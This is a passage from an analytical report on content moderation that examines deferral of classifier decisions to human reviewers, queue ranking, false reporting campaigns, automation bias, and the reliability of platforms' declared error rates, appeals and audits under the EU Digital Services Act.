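The basic classifier was right about 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments. If a person reviews 10% of the comments, accuracy rises to 96.3% when 40% of those reviews correct a mistake, but only to 93.3% when 10% do. Choosing comments whose classification is uncertain could raise the share of reviews that correct a mistake by more than 30 percentage points, and on Wikipedia it helped more than any change to the classifier. Reviewing the comments with the highest scores mostly confirms decisions the classifier got right.

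Choosing scores near 0.5 treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. When one is worse than the other, the platform should rank posts by the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × W, which is the expected loss from the better automatic decision. With the values of M and W above, this loss is highest at p = 2/7. Yadav tried the same approach, counting a miss as five times as bad as a wrong removal. This ranking clearly beat choosing comments at random, while choosing calibrated probabilities near 0.5 did slightly worse than random.

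For rare violations, it does make sense to review the posts with the highest scores, because few posts have a p above 2/7. In the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Only about 3 in 1,000 tweets were hateful, so roughly 1 in 22 tweets in that top group would be hateful, which gives a p of about 0.045. With the costs above, such a tweet is worth reviewing if reviewers are always right, but not if they err 10% of the time.

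Learning to defer takes account of the reviewer's mistakes as well as the classifier's. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) minimizes the sum of the software's losses on the posts it decides and people's losses on the posts it defers. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 30% of posts with new slang and 40% of posts in a regional dialect. If reviewers misjudge 5% of the slang posts but 45% of the dialect posts, because they don't know the dialect, the system should defer only the slang posts. Training such a system requires both reviewers' decisions and reliable correct answers for the same posts. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explores a simpler alternative, in which moderators decide in advance when to trust the model.

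Platforms that moderate with language models need a test suited to those models for deciding which posts a person should review. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. On about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, this method sent 148 to people, compared with 331 for the best simpler method. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 when no decisions were sent to people.

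That saving is overstated because the cost formula counts each caught mistake twice, once by removing its cost and again as a credit. The study's prices and error counts imply that each method caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. Counting each catch once, the simpler method costs roughly $220 and the new one $120. The new method therefore needs far fewer reviews than the simpler one but costs only slightly less than trusting the model every time. One reason is that the study prices a review at 64% of a mistake, so a review saves money only when the model is more likely wrong than right.

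Much of this research treats the burden of each review as fixed, but on a real platform each deferred post also delays the review of others. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) therefore criticize the fixed thresholds that platforms typically use. In their system, the software defers a post only if the expected harm of deciding automatically, over the time people will see the post, outweighs the delay another review would cause. It estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so r in effect rises and falls with the queue.

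Lykouris and Weng also point out that the classifier gets labels only for posts that people review. If nobody reviews a certain kind of post, the classifier may keep misjudging it. Their system reserves one place in the queue for a post whose label would be especially informative. They prove that this works nearly as well as possible, though the proof assumes that reviewers are always right.

### Mistakes the software is sure about

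Deferral works only if the posts that the software misjudges get scores in the range sent to reviewers, and a disguise can push a post's score below that range. Suppose a threat would normally get p = 0.9, which sends it to a reviewer. If a disguise lowers p to 0.3, the post still goes to a reviewer, who will probably recognize the threat. If it lowers p to 0.01, the estimated cost of leaving the post up is 0.5, less than the cost of a review, so the post stays up without review. The actual cost is 50. A shortage of staff makes evasion easier, because raising the lower threshold from 0.02 to 0.2 lets a post avoid review with a smaller drop in its score.

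A classifier can make confident mistakes even when no one is trying to fool it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) attributes many of these mistakes to gaps in the training data. It gives the example of an image classifier that misjudges white dogs with high confidence, so its confidence scores don't reveal the errors.

New kinds of data have a similar effect. When Kivlichan and colleagues moved their basic classifier from Wikipedia to comments on news sites, the chance that it scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from 97% to 78%. A different paper also titled *Beyond Accuracy* tested deferral on satellite images. As the images became less like the training data, deferring the least confident 10% of cases stopped improving accuracy on the rest, and with the most overconfident models it made accuracy worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025)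 reports the same growing overconfidence in tests that included artificially degraded photographs.

The model in Yadav's study was often most confident about sarcastic and coded comments that divided the raters, and its confidence identified the most disputed comments no better than chance. A platform that sends people only the posts its model is unsure about may therefore keep satire and coded language from the reviewers best placed to judge them. The study identified disputed comments much better by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how undecided the answers were. But this method didn't work on hate-speech data from another platform, and it did almost nothing to reduce costs.

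Another warning sign is a decision that changes with the form of a post. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares the software's decisions on two versions of a post, one of which mixes languages, and defers the post if the decisions differ. A platform could also compare the decisions made before and after cleaning up a post's text, but this would miss any disguise that the cleaning doesn't undo.

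Random sampling can reveal confident mistakes because it doesn't depend on the score. It is good for measuring these mistakes and collecting training examples, but it catches very few of the misclassified posts. On the imaginary platform, reviewing 10,000 random unflagged posts a day would find, on average, one of the 100,000 unflagged violations. Facebook (2019) says that users see violating content partly because nobody detects or reports some posts, and that its prevalence measure captures these posts.

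User reports can send a post to a reviewer after the software has passed it. Suppose the software gives a post a probability p = 0.01 of breaking the rule, and readers report 5% of posts that break the rule but only 0.05% of permitted ones. A report then raises p to about 0.5, well within the range for review. But if the platform lets the same software judge reported posts, a disguise that worked at upload will probably work again.

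### Ranking the queue

By 2020 Facebook had stopped taking reports simply in chronological order and was ranking posts by how harmful they were likely to be. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe a later version from inside Meta, which then had about 15,000 reviewers checking over 2 million items a day. They define the value of reviewing a post as:

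Integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Severity is a number that Meta assigns to each kind of violation, with zero for a permitted post. The system has to predict it before the review, so the prediction reflects both how likely a violation is and how serious it would be. The constant stops serious posts with small audiences from sinking to the bottom, as these invented figures illustrate:

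| | Predicted views | Predicted severity | Value, constant of 0 | Value, constant of 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insult that is going viral | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 102,000 |
| Threat in a small group | 200 | 60 | 12,000 | 132,000 |
| Possible spam | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 3,500 |

The system also gives priority to posts whose value is changing fastest. If two equally serious posts will each get 50,000 more views, one within an hour and the other over a month, a reviewer should see the faster-spreading one first. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) explains that this is difficult because the harm from a delay depends on future views, which the platform can only estimate.

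The severity numbers are harder to defend than the view counts. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) said that the company could sort harms such as terrorist propaganda and child-abuse images into categories but could not compare them numerically. The later formula does compare harms numerically, so someone at Meta has to decide how many views of one violation are as bad as a single view of another. Avadhanula and colleagues don't list the numbers.

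Meta's many classifiers score posts on different scales, so the system rescales the scores using reviewers' recent decisions. It updates the rescaling every five minutes and ranks each post by its highest rescaled score. It gives extra weight to classifiers whose reliability is uncertain, so reviewers see some posts partly because their decisions will help measure how reliable those classifiers are. This does little to bring a well-disguised post to review, because the extra weight only multiplies a score that is already near zero.

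In an August 2021 test covering more than 2 million reviews, the new ranking raised total integrity value by 13% with the same number of reviewers. The old ranking would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%, and integrity value doesn't count wrong removals.

Strict ranking can also leave some queues waiting indefinitely. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) simulated Facebook's queues and compared reviewing groups of queues in strict order with giving each group a fixed share of reviewers' time. The strict order achieved more when reviewers were scarce, while fixed shares achieved more when there were enough reviewers to get past the top group.

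Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that Twitter prioritized widely seen hate in 2022. Hateful tweets with more early engagement were no more likely to disappear than others, although the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

### Coordinated false reporting

In coordinated false reporting, a group repeatedly reports a permitted post to get it removed or to waste reviewers' time.

In the earlier example, one report raised p from 0.01 to about 0.5. If the software treats a second report as equally strong, independent evidence, p rises to 0.99, above the threshold for automatic removal. Two people acting together could then get a permitted post removed without any reviewer seeing it, even though their reports aren't independent. If a group reports whatever its organizer chooses, its reports carry no information about whether the post breaks a rule, and p should stay at 0.01.

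A reporting campaign can harm other users by slowing the review queue. In the system that Makhijani and colleagues describe, two reports about one post could create two review jobs, and a report about a page could create jobs for several of its posts. Facebook has said that automation helps it avoid repeating work on identical reports.

A small increase in work can cause long delays when reviewers have little time to spare. In one of the simulations, reassigning a queue raised the share of reviewers' time spent on jobs from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22. That simulation did not include false reports, but a campaign of them that used up the last few per cent of reviewers' time could cause similar delays, leaving harmful posts up longer.

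A platform can combine all reports about a post into one job, discount reports from linked accounts and give more weight to people whose earlier reports were right. Once a reviewer has cleared a post, more reports of the same kind need not reopen the case. These defences can also discount honest reports. Thousands of people may report a video of a real killing within minutes, which looks much like a coordinated campaign. Someone who reports coded abuse that reviewers fail to recognize will be rated as unreliable, and their later reports will count for less. It is safer to let reports move a post up the queue but not trigger its removal by themselves.

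The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded notices and then stop processing their notices for a time. This does little against a large campaign in which each person reports only once.

### How software influences the reviewer

Software can still affect a human reviewer's decision if the reviewer sees how it classified the post. The reviewer may show automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

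In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correction themselves. Those with favourable attitudes to AI also relied on it too much, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. Moderation could have the same problem if a reviewer can approve a post with one click but has to choose a rule to remove it. If the software has already filled in the rule, confirming the removal may be the easiest choice.

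The participants who checked emissions figures were not professionals, and their task differed from moderation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Experienced reviewers may therefore be less prone to it, though they may have only seconds for each post.

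Automation bias makes human review less useful. Suppose the software's suggestions are wrong on 30% of deferred posts, and reviewers working alone would be wrong on 10%. If reviewers accept the suggestion without thinking half the time, they will be wrong on 20%. The platform still pays for every review, but the error rate falls by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

Suggestions can sometimes help. *Power Echoes* (2026) gave 50 people disputes between parties of unequal power, and gave some of them suggestions as well. The researchers had prepared these from real moderators' judgements but labelled them as AI-generated. Biases remained in both groups, but the suggestions reduced some of them. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that structured explanations made professional moderators 7.4% faster, which saves money but does not necessarily improve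 decisions. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and moderators often ignored them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and software working together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. The loss occurred in decision tasks, the kind most like moderation. Combinations did better when people alone outperformed the software, which supports giving reviewers the posts they judge better than the software does.

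Results are more encouraging when people and software judge separately. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes it as well documented that statistically combining their independent judgements gives better results than either one alone. A platform could approximate this by hiding the software's verdict until the reviewer has decided, then sending disagreements to a second reviewer. This would cost more per post, but the platform could first try it on a sample and compare the results with those of reviewers who see the verdict from the start.

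## Error rates found by sampling, appeals and outside review

Meta estimates how often it removes posts wrongly by having people judge again a sample of the posts it has acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the share that these people label as violating is the company's estimate of precision. Two people may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. The estimate covers most enforcement on Facebook and Instagram, by both software and human reviewers.

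Meta gives the result as a range with 95% confidence. If precision is 91%, a simple random sample of about 3,150 posts gives a range of one percentage point either way. That range accounts for sampling error but not for labelling mistakes. Suppose true precision is 91% and labellers misjudge 3% of the posts in that 91% and 3% of the rest. With one labeller per post, measured precision will be about 88.5%, however large the sample. With two labellers and a tiebreaker who make their mistakes independently, it will be 90.8%.

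Changes in how reviewers label samples can alter a measured rate a lot. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training and review workflows that affected labelling. Precision also depends on labelled samples, so a small difference in precision between two reports may come from changes in labelling.

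Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta first published such figures in December 2025, after years of requests. According to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, experts commissioned by Facebook asked for precision and recall figures in 2019, and Facebook gave a non-committal answer, although it already used such measures internally.

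### One performance in several numbers

A precision of 91% means that about one removal in eleven is a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also gives mistakes as a share of all content, which makes the error rate look much lower. Of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, Meta removed less than 1%, and it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. The report also acknowledges that about one removal in ten was wrong.

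These statements are consistent because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. Suppose people produce 300 billion items in a quarter, and Meta removes 1.5 billion of them with 90% precision and misses as many violating items as it correctly removes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Accuracy | 99.5% |
| Precision | 90% |
| Recall | 50% |
| Share of all items wrongly removed | 0.05% |
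| Items wrongly removed in the quarter | 150 million |
| Items wrongly removed per day | 1.6 million |

The share of all posted items that are wrongly removed is a poor measure of the quality of decisions. If Meta removed half as many items and each removal were as likely to be wrong as before, this share would halve. It would also fall if people posted more harmless material.

Meta calls the number of wrong removals its false positive volume. *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company calculates this number but doesn't give the total. For each part of the platform, such as each type of violation, Meta estimates the share of removals that were wrong and multiplies it by the number of removals. It then adds up the results. Meta estimates the parts separately because they differ greatly in size. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items for spam each quarter, but on fewer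 than 10 million for violence and incitement.

If spam removals were 95% precise and removals for violence were 60% precise (both rates are invented), 300 million spam removals would include 15 million mistakes, and 8 million removals for violence would include 3.2 million. Overall precision would be 94%, close to the figure for spam, even though two in five removals for violence were wrong. Meta's published averages could hide differences like this. Where Meta has too few samples for a reliable estimate, it uses the precision of the next larger grouping, so the error rate for a small category may be based mostly on posts outside it.

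Averages over time can also hide brief rises in errors. Meta reported a steady error rate for the last quarter of 2025, except for a "very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. If false positives doubled for three days out of 92, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3%.

### Figures declared to the European Union

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms declared in the EU's common reporting format for the second half of 2025. The platforms measured these themselves. The last column of the table is not in their study. It shows what share of the judged items must have broken the rules if a platform calculated all three measures on the same set:

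Implied share = (1 − accuracy) / (recall × (1/precision + 1/recall − 2))

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
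| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its software missed nearly half of the violations. This is possible because violations are rare, as in the worked example in the first section.

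TikTok's reported recall is far higher than Facebook's, but its three figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items it judged broke the rules. A random sample of TikTok videos would contain a much smaller share of violations. The set may have consisted mostly of videos that the software or a reviewer already suspected, in which case the recall figure omits violations that nobody suspected. Flagging every item in such a set would give an accuracy of about 96%, higher than the 91.8% that TikTok reported.

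Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of decisions. It reported 84% accuracy, but its precision and recall imply at least about 90%. Snapchat may have averaged the measures over different systems or countries. If other platforms did the same, their implied shares are only rough. The LinkedIn and Pinterest values are rough anyway because of rounding. Ranking the eight platforms by recall would be a mistake, since they evidently did not measure the same thing.

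For roughly the same period, Meta reported lower precision worldwide than in the EU, at just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, compared with 96% and 97% in the EU reports. Part of the gap may arise because the global figures include reviewers' decisions, while the EU figures measure automated systems. Posts in the EU may also be easier to judge ("Which languages and groups bear the errors").

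Changing definitions make it hard to compare a platform's accuracy over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, without defining accuracy. The figure for the next six months, in the common format, was 91.8%. The drop could reflect worse decisions or a change in how TikTok counted them.

### YouTube's recall of 0.15%

YouTube's recall for user content, the strangest figure in the table, would mean, if taken literally, that its software caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations. A program that flagged nothing would achieve the same 98.92% accuracy.

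Trujillo and colleagues point out the near-zero recall but give no explanation from YouTube. A few months earlier, however, Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) had said that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content on YouTube. As an indicator of how well they work, it gives the violative view rate, YouTube's equivalent of prevalence, which was 14 or 15 views in every 10,000 in the second quarter of 2025, not counting spam.

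That rate doesn't measure recall, because it also falls when people find and remove violating videos. But software that missed 99.85% of violations would be hard to reconcile with Google's account. YouTube may have counted a violation as caught only if software removed it without human involvement, so a video that software found and a reviewer then removed would count as a miss.

The declared figures imply that YouTube's software flagged about one item in 53,000. YouTube reported nearly 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. At that rate, YouTube would have had to judge about 160 billion items for software alone to have taken even a tenth of those actions. The recall figure therefore probably covers a small part of YouTube's automated moderation or uses an unusual definition of a miss. Until YouTube explains the figure, it is no basis for saying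 that the software misses nearly everything.

### Reports that disagree with the public database

Besides the periodic reports, platforms must send each statement of reasons to the EU's public database "without undue delay". The reports and the database describe the same moderation, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that their categories now match so that people can check them against each other. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two using the 630 million statements that the eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

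| | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
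| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

The legal exemption for deceptive high-volume commercial content may explain some of the missing statements, but it can't explain the cases where the database has more actions than the report. For actions that followed a notice of illegal content, for example, Snapchat filed 1,755,538 statements but reported 2,961 actions.

The two sources also differ on whether people or software made the decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, even though it had supposedly acted on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call that implausible.

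Late filing is another problem. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was about 31 days, compared with nearly 18 for TikTok. Trujillo and colleagues, who rated the quality of reporting rather than moderation, gave X the lowest possible score for its database records but one of the highest for its report. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two.

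Researchers could not calculate error rates even from a complete database, because it contains information about each decision but not the post itself, which they would need to judge whether, for example, a joke was hateful. Missing statements still matter, because an auditor sampling from the database would miss any decisions that a platform had failed to file. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks of the reports before publication, which would catch formatting errors and some contradictions. Meta has since published its EU reports for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, so researchers can repeat the comparison.

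### Why appeals overstate or understate errors

Appeals provide a second judgement on millions of decisions without sampling. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed against 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

How far this is from the share of all decisions that were wrong depends on who appeals. Let w be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b the share of correctly treated users who appeal. If the platform decides every appeal correctly:

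Overturn rate = (w × a) / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100,000 posts out of a million removals, so w is 10%.

| Wrongly treated users who appeal | Correctly treated users who appeal | Successful appeals | All appeals | Overturn rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1% | 20,000 | 29,000 | 69% |
| 20% | 3% | 20,000 | 47,000 | 43% |
| 5% | 5% | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10% |

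The platform's decisions are equally good in every row, but the overturn rate matches the true error rate only when wrongly and correctly treated users are equally likely to appeal. If the error rate is 9%, Meta's latest estimate for Facebook, an overturn rate of 30% would mean that wrongly treated users were about 4.3 times as likely to appeal as the others. That is plausible, though the Commission's figure covers many platforms besides Facebook.

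A change in successful appeals can still be a useful warning. According to Davy, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was making more mistakes, but it doesn't show what share of the 66.6 million actions were wrong. If the extra actions affected people who were less likely to appeal, mistakes could have grown much more than successful appeals did.

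The total also combines very different decisions. Google reported these outcomes for EU complaints in the first half of 2025. The percentages exclude complaints that ended without a decision.

| | Decision upheld | Decision reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Shopping | 489,655 | 1,326,259 | 73% |
| Google Maps | 814,957 | 1,301,179 | 61% |
| YouTube | 193,764 | 247,357 | 56% |
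| Advertisements on YouTube | 1,093,121 | 619,437 | 36% |
| Account terminations and some advertising notices | 525,731 | 40,727 | 7% |

Most of YouTube's reversals concerned limits on earning money from a video, so a 56% overturn rate is weak evidence of how often YouTube removes videos wrongly. Some reversals may not have corrected a mistake, because Google can reverse a decision after the user supplies new information.

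Most complaints to platforms object to action the platform took. Of the 489,532 complaints about YouTube, only 5,782 (about 1.2%) objected to its refusal to act on a report. An internal overturn rate therefore mainly reflects false positives. Users can complain about a false negative only after reporting the post, and many will not bother to report it if the process is difficult. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (3 December 2026) reported that Meta has to simplify reporting on Facebook and Instagram.

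### A second opinion from Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the certified outside bodies that users in the EU can take disputes to. It judges whether Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube have followed their own policies, with reference to human rights.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received over 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content.

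| | Cases with content examined | Centre disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Post left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Post left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Post removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The first row includes the cases in the second. Posts left up account for nearly three quarters of the total, so the 59% mostly reflects false negatives, unlike the overturn rates for complaints to YouTube. The overall rate would probably have been lower if more people with suspended accounts had got a full review, even with no change in how platforms moderate.

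The 70% figure for hate speech depends on who searched for the posts. Three civil-society organisations that campaign against hate submitted disputes about posts that platforms had left up. The Centre examined the content in more than 1,000 of these disputes and agreed with the organisations in 68% of them. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its cases, and the Polish association Never Again won 64%. People who know a platform's rules and look for clear violations should win more often than people who report whatever offends them.

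The Centre also sees only the reports that a platform refused to act on, so its disagreement rate does not measure how well the platform handles reports overall. Suppose an organisation reports 1,000 posts. If the platform rightly removes 900 and the Centre disagrees about 70 of the 100 left up, the disagreement rate is 70%, and by the Centre's standard the platform handled 93% of the reports correctly. If the platform rightly removes only 100 and the Centre disagrees about 630 of the 900 left up, the rate is still 70%, but the platform handled only 37% of the reports correctly by the same standard.

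For the same reason, the Centre's figures are a poor way to rank platforms. It disagreed with 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech and with 58% of YouTube's, but the posts the groups reported to each platform may have differed in kind and language.

In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the posts compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules explicitly forbid. The Centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 cases it had examined. These cases show that Instagram left up clear violations even after people reported them, but they don't show its overall error rate.

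The results on misinformation suggest that the Centre does not simply favour the people who come to it. It agreed with the platforms on all 12 posts removed as misinformation and on 69% of the 310 that they had left up. Its judgements can still be wrong, particularly where trained reviewers would disagree. Of its more than 1,000 decisions on the campaigners' cases, the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out.

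### Suspended accounts and missing evidence

When a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions, or 72%. These default rulings do not establish that the platform was wrong.

Counting default rulings as errors would raise the Centre's rate of disagreement from 59% to 88%. If the platforms were right in all of these unseen cases, the rate would be 17%. The evidence can't narrow this range unless the unseen cases resemble the others, and there is little reason to assume they do.

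The problem is worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, but the Centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases, disagreeing with the platform in about 45 of them. Depending on the undecided cases, the platforms could have been wrong in about 1% to 98% of the eligible disputes.

The published rate of 35% is likely to be biased, but the direction is uncertain. If a platform sends evidence mainly when its case is strong, its suspensions will look more accurate than they are. But if it can most easily find the content that led to recent, automated suspensions, and these are wrong more often, its suspensions will look less accurate than they are.

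Appeals Centre Europe says platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied the agreed details. Sometimes they send only the user's profile text. YouTube initially sent nothing. It said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun sending content.

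Even with better cooperation, the Centre could not fully judge some suspensions, because it asks only for the last post that led to each one. In one case, a Romanian user lost a TikTok account over a post that TikTok considered hateful. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. One post can be enough to judge a case like this, but a platform may also suspend an account for a series of smaller violations. A reviewer would then need to see all of them and check whether each earlier penalty was right.

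### Legal duties and the yearly audit

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders several ways to check platforms' decisions. The largest platforms must report twice a year, with indicators of accuracy for each official EU language. Platforms must also have staff supervise decisions on complaints, and if a user takes a dispute to a certified outside body, the platform must engage with that body in good faith.

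Human supervision makes an appeal more than a second run of the same classifier, but the review is still not independent, because the supervising staff work for the platform or its contractors and use the same internal reading of the rules. If that reading is wrong, the appeal will probably confirm the original mistake. The duty to supervise also does not specify how carefully a person must examine each complaint. Google settles the median complaint about YouTube in less than a day, but this figure does not show how much of that time a person spent on it.

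The Act also requires the largest platforms to have a yearly independent audit and publish the results. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the documents as long and hard to understand, and they have helped build a searchable library of them. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists an audit recommendation on the company's transparency reports, and the audit firm KPMG counts transparency reporting among the problems that recur in audits.

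However, checking that a company followed a procedure does not show whether its decisions were right. Davy finds that the first audits hardly dealt with how to measure the effectiveness of moderation. Independent researchers could do some of this work, but they need data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, as EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU’s internet transparency rules* (2025) reports. Public data would not be enough anyway, since removed posts are no longer public.

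### What an outside audit should sample

To measure how often a platform is wrong, an auditor needs random samples of both the posts the platform acted on and the posts it left up. The auditor should draw these samples from the platform's internal logs, because the public database omits too many decisions and a platform that chooses the cases can leave out the embarrassing ones.

To measure precision, the auditor should sample decisions under each rule separately and distinguish those made by software from those made by reviewers. Otherwise spam will dominate the result. The sample should include demotions, which users may not notice, and removals that nobody appealed. Comparing the error rates of appealed and unappealed removals would show how far the overturn rate is from the true error rate.

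For recall, the auditor can reduce the labelling by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily, provided that every post has a known chance of selection. Each violation in the sample then stands for several others:

Estimated violations = sum, over the violations found, of 1 / (chance of selecting that post)

On the imaginary platform from the first section, the software flags 900,000 violations a day and leaves 994 million posts unflagged. An auditor might get these results:

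| Unflagged posts | Number | Sampled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest-scoring | 10 million | 5,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| All others | 984.1 million | 50,000 | 1 | 19,700 |

The estimate is about 100,000 missed violations, for a recall of 90%, but it depends heavily on the single violation in the second row. Allowing for chance in that row alone, the true number of missed violations in that row could be from about 500 to 110,000, so recall could be between 83% and 92%. Skipping the low-scoring posts would save most of the work but leave out well-disguised posts. A separate sample of views would show how many people saw the violations the platform missed.

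The people who label the samples should know the language, see the conversation around each post and apply the rules that were in force at the time. For suspensions, they also need the account's full record of violations. They should not know what the platform decided. The audit should report how often they disagree, because removing a post that careful reviewers disagree about is a different kind of error from removing a harmless holiday photograph.

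Finally, the auditor has to account for any evidence the platform fails to produce. Suppose 9% of the decisions the auditor can examine are wrong. If 3% of the sample is missing, the error rate for the whole sample is between about 9% and 12%. If 72% is missing, as in the Appeals Centre's decisions, the rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 75%.

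## Which languages and groups bear the errors

The error rates in the last section are averages over very different users, so they can hide differences between groups. A platform may wrongly remove more of one group's posts than of others', and also leave up more of the abuse aimed at that group. In this invented example, a platform has one large and one small group of users, and other people post abuse aimed at each.

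| | Large group | Small group | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permitted posts by members | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 900 (0.1%) | 600 (0.6%) | 1,500 (0.15%) |
| Abusive posts aimed at members | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly removed (recall) | 8,100 (90%) | 400 (40%) | 8,500 (85%) |
| Precision | 90% | 40% | 85% |

Precision and recall are both 85% overall, close to the large group's figures, but only 40% in the small group. Members of the small group are six times as likely to lose a permitted post, and 60% of the abuse aimed at them stays up. Counting removals would not reveal this difference, because wrong removals equal missed abusive posts in every column, so the platform removes exactly as many posts as there are abusive ones.

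Changing the threshold for the small group would reduce either wrongful removals or missed abuse, but increase the other. To reduce both, the platform needs scores that better separate an insult from a group member's joke that uses the same word. Until it has them, the group may be right to complain of both censorship and neglect.

Hartmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Moderation* that commercial text-moderation services both over-moderate and under-moderate variations in language and hate speech aimed at groups. The Twitch audit found that AutoMod similarly blocked most inoffensive statements containing sensitive phrases but missed nearly all implicit hate.

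### What platforms declare by language

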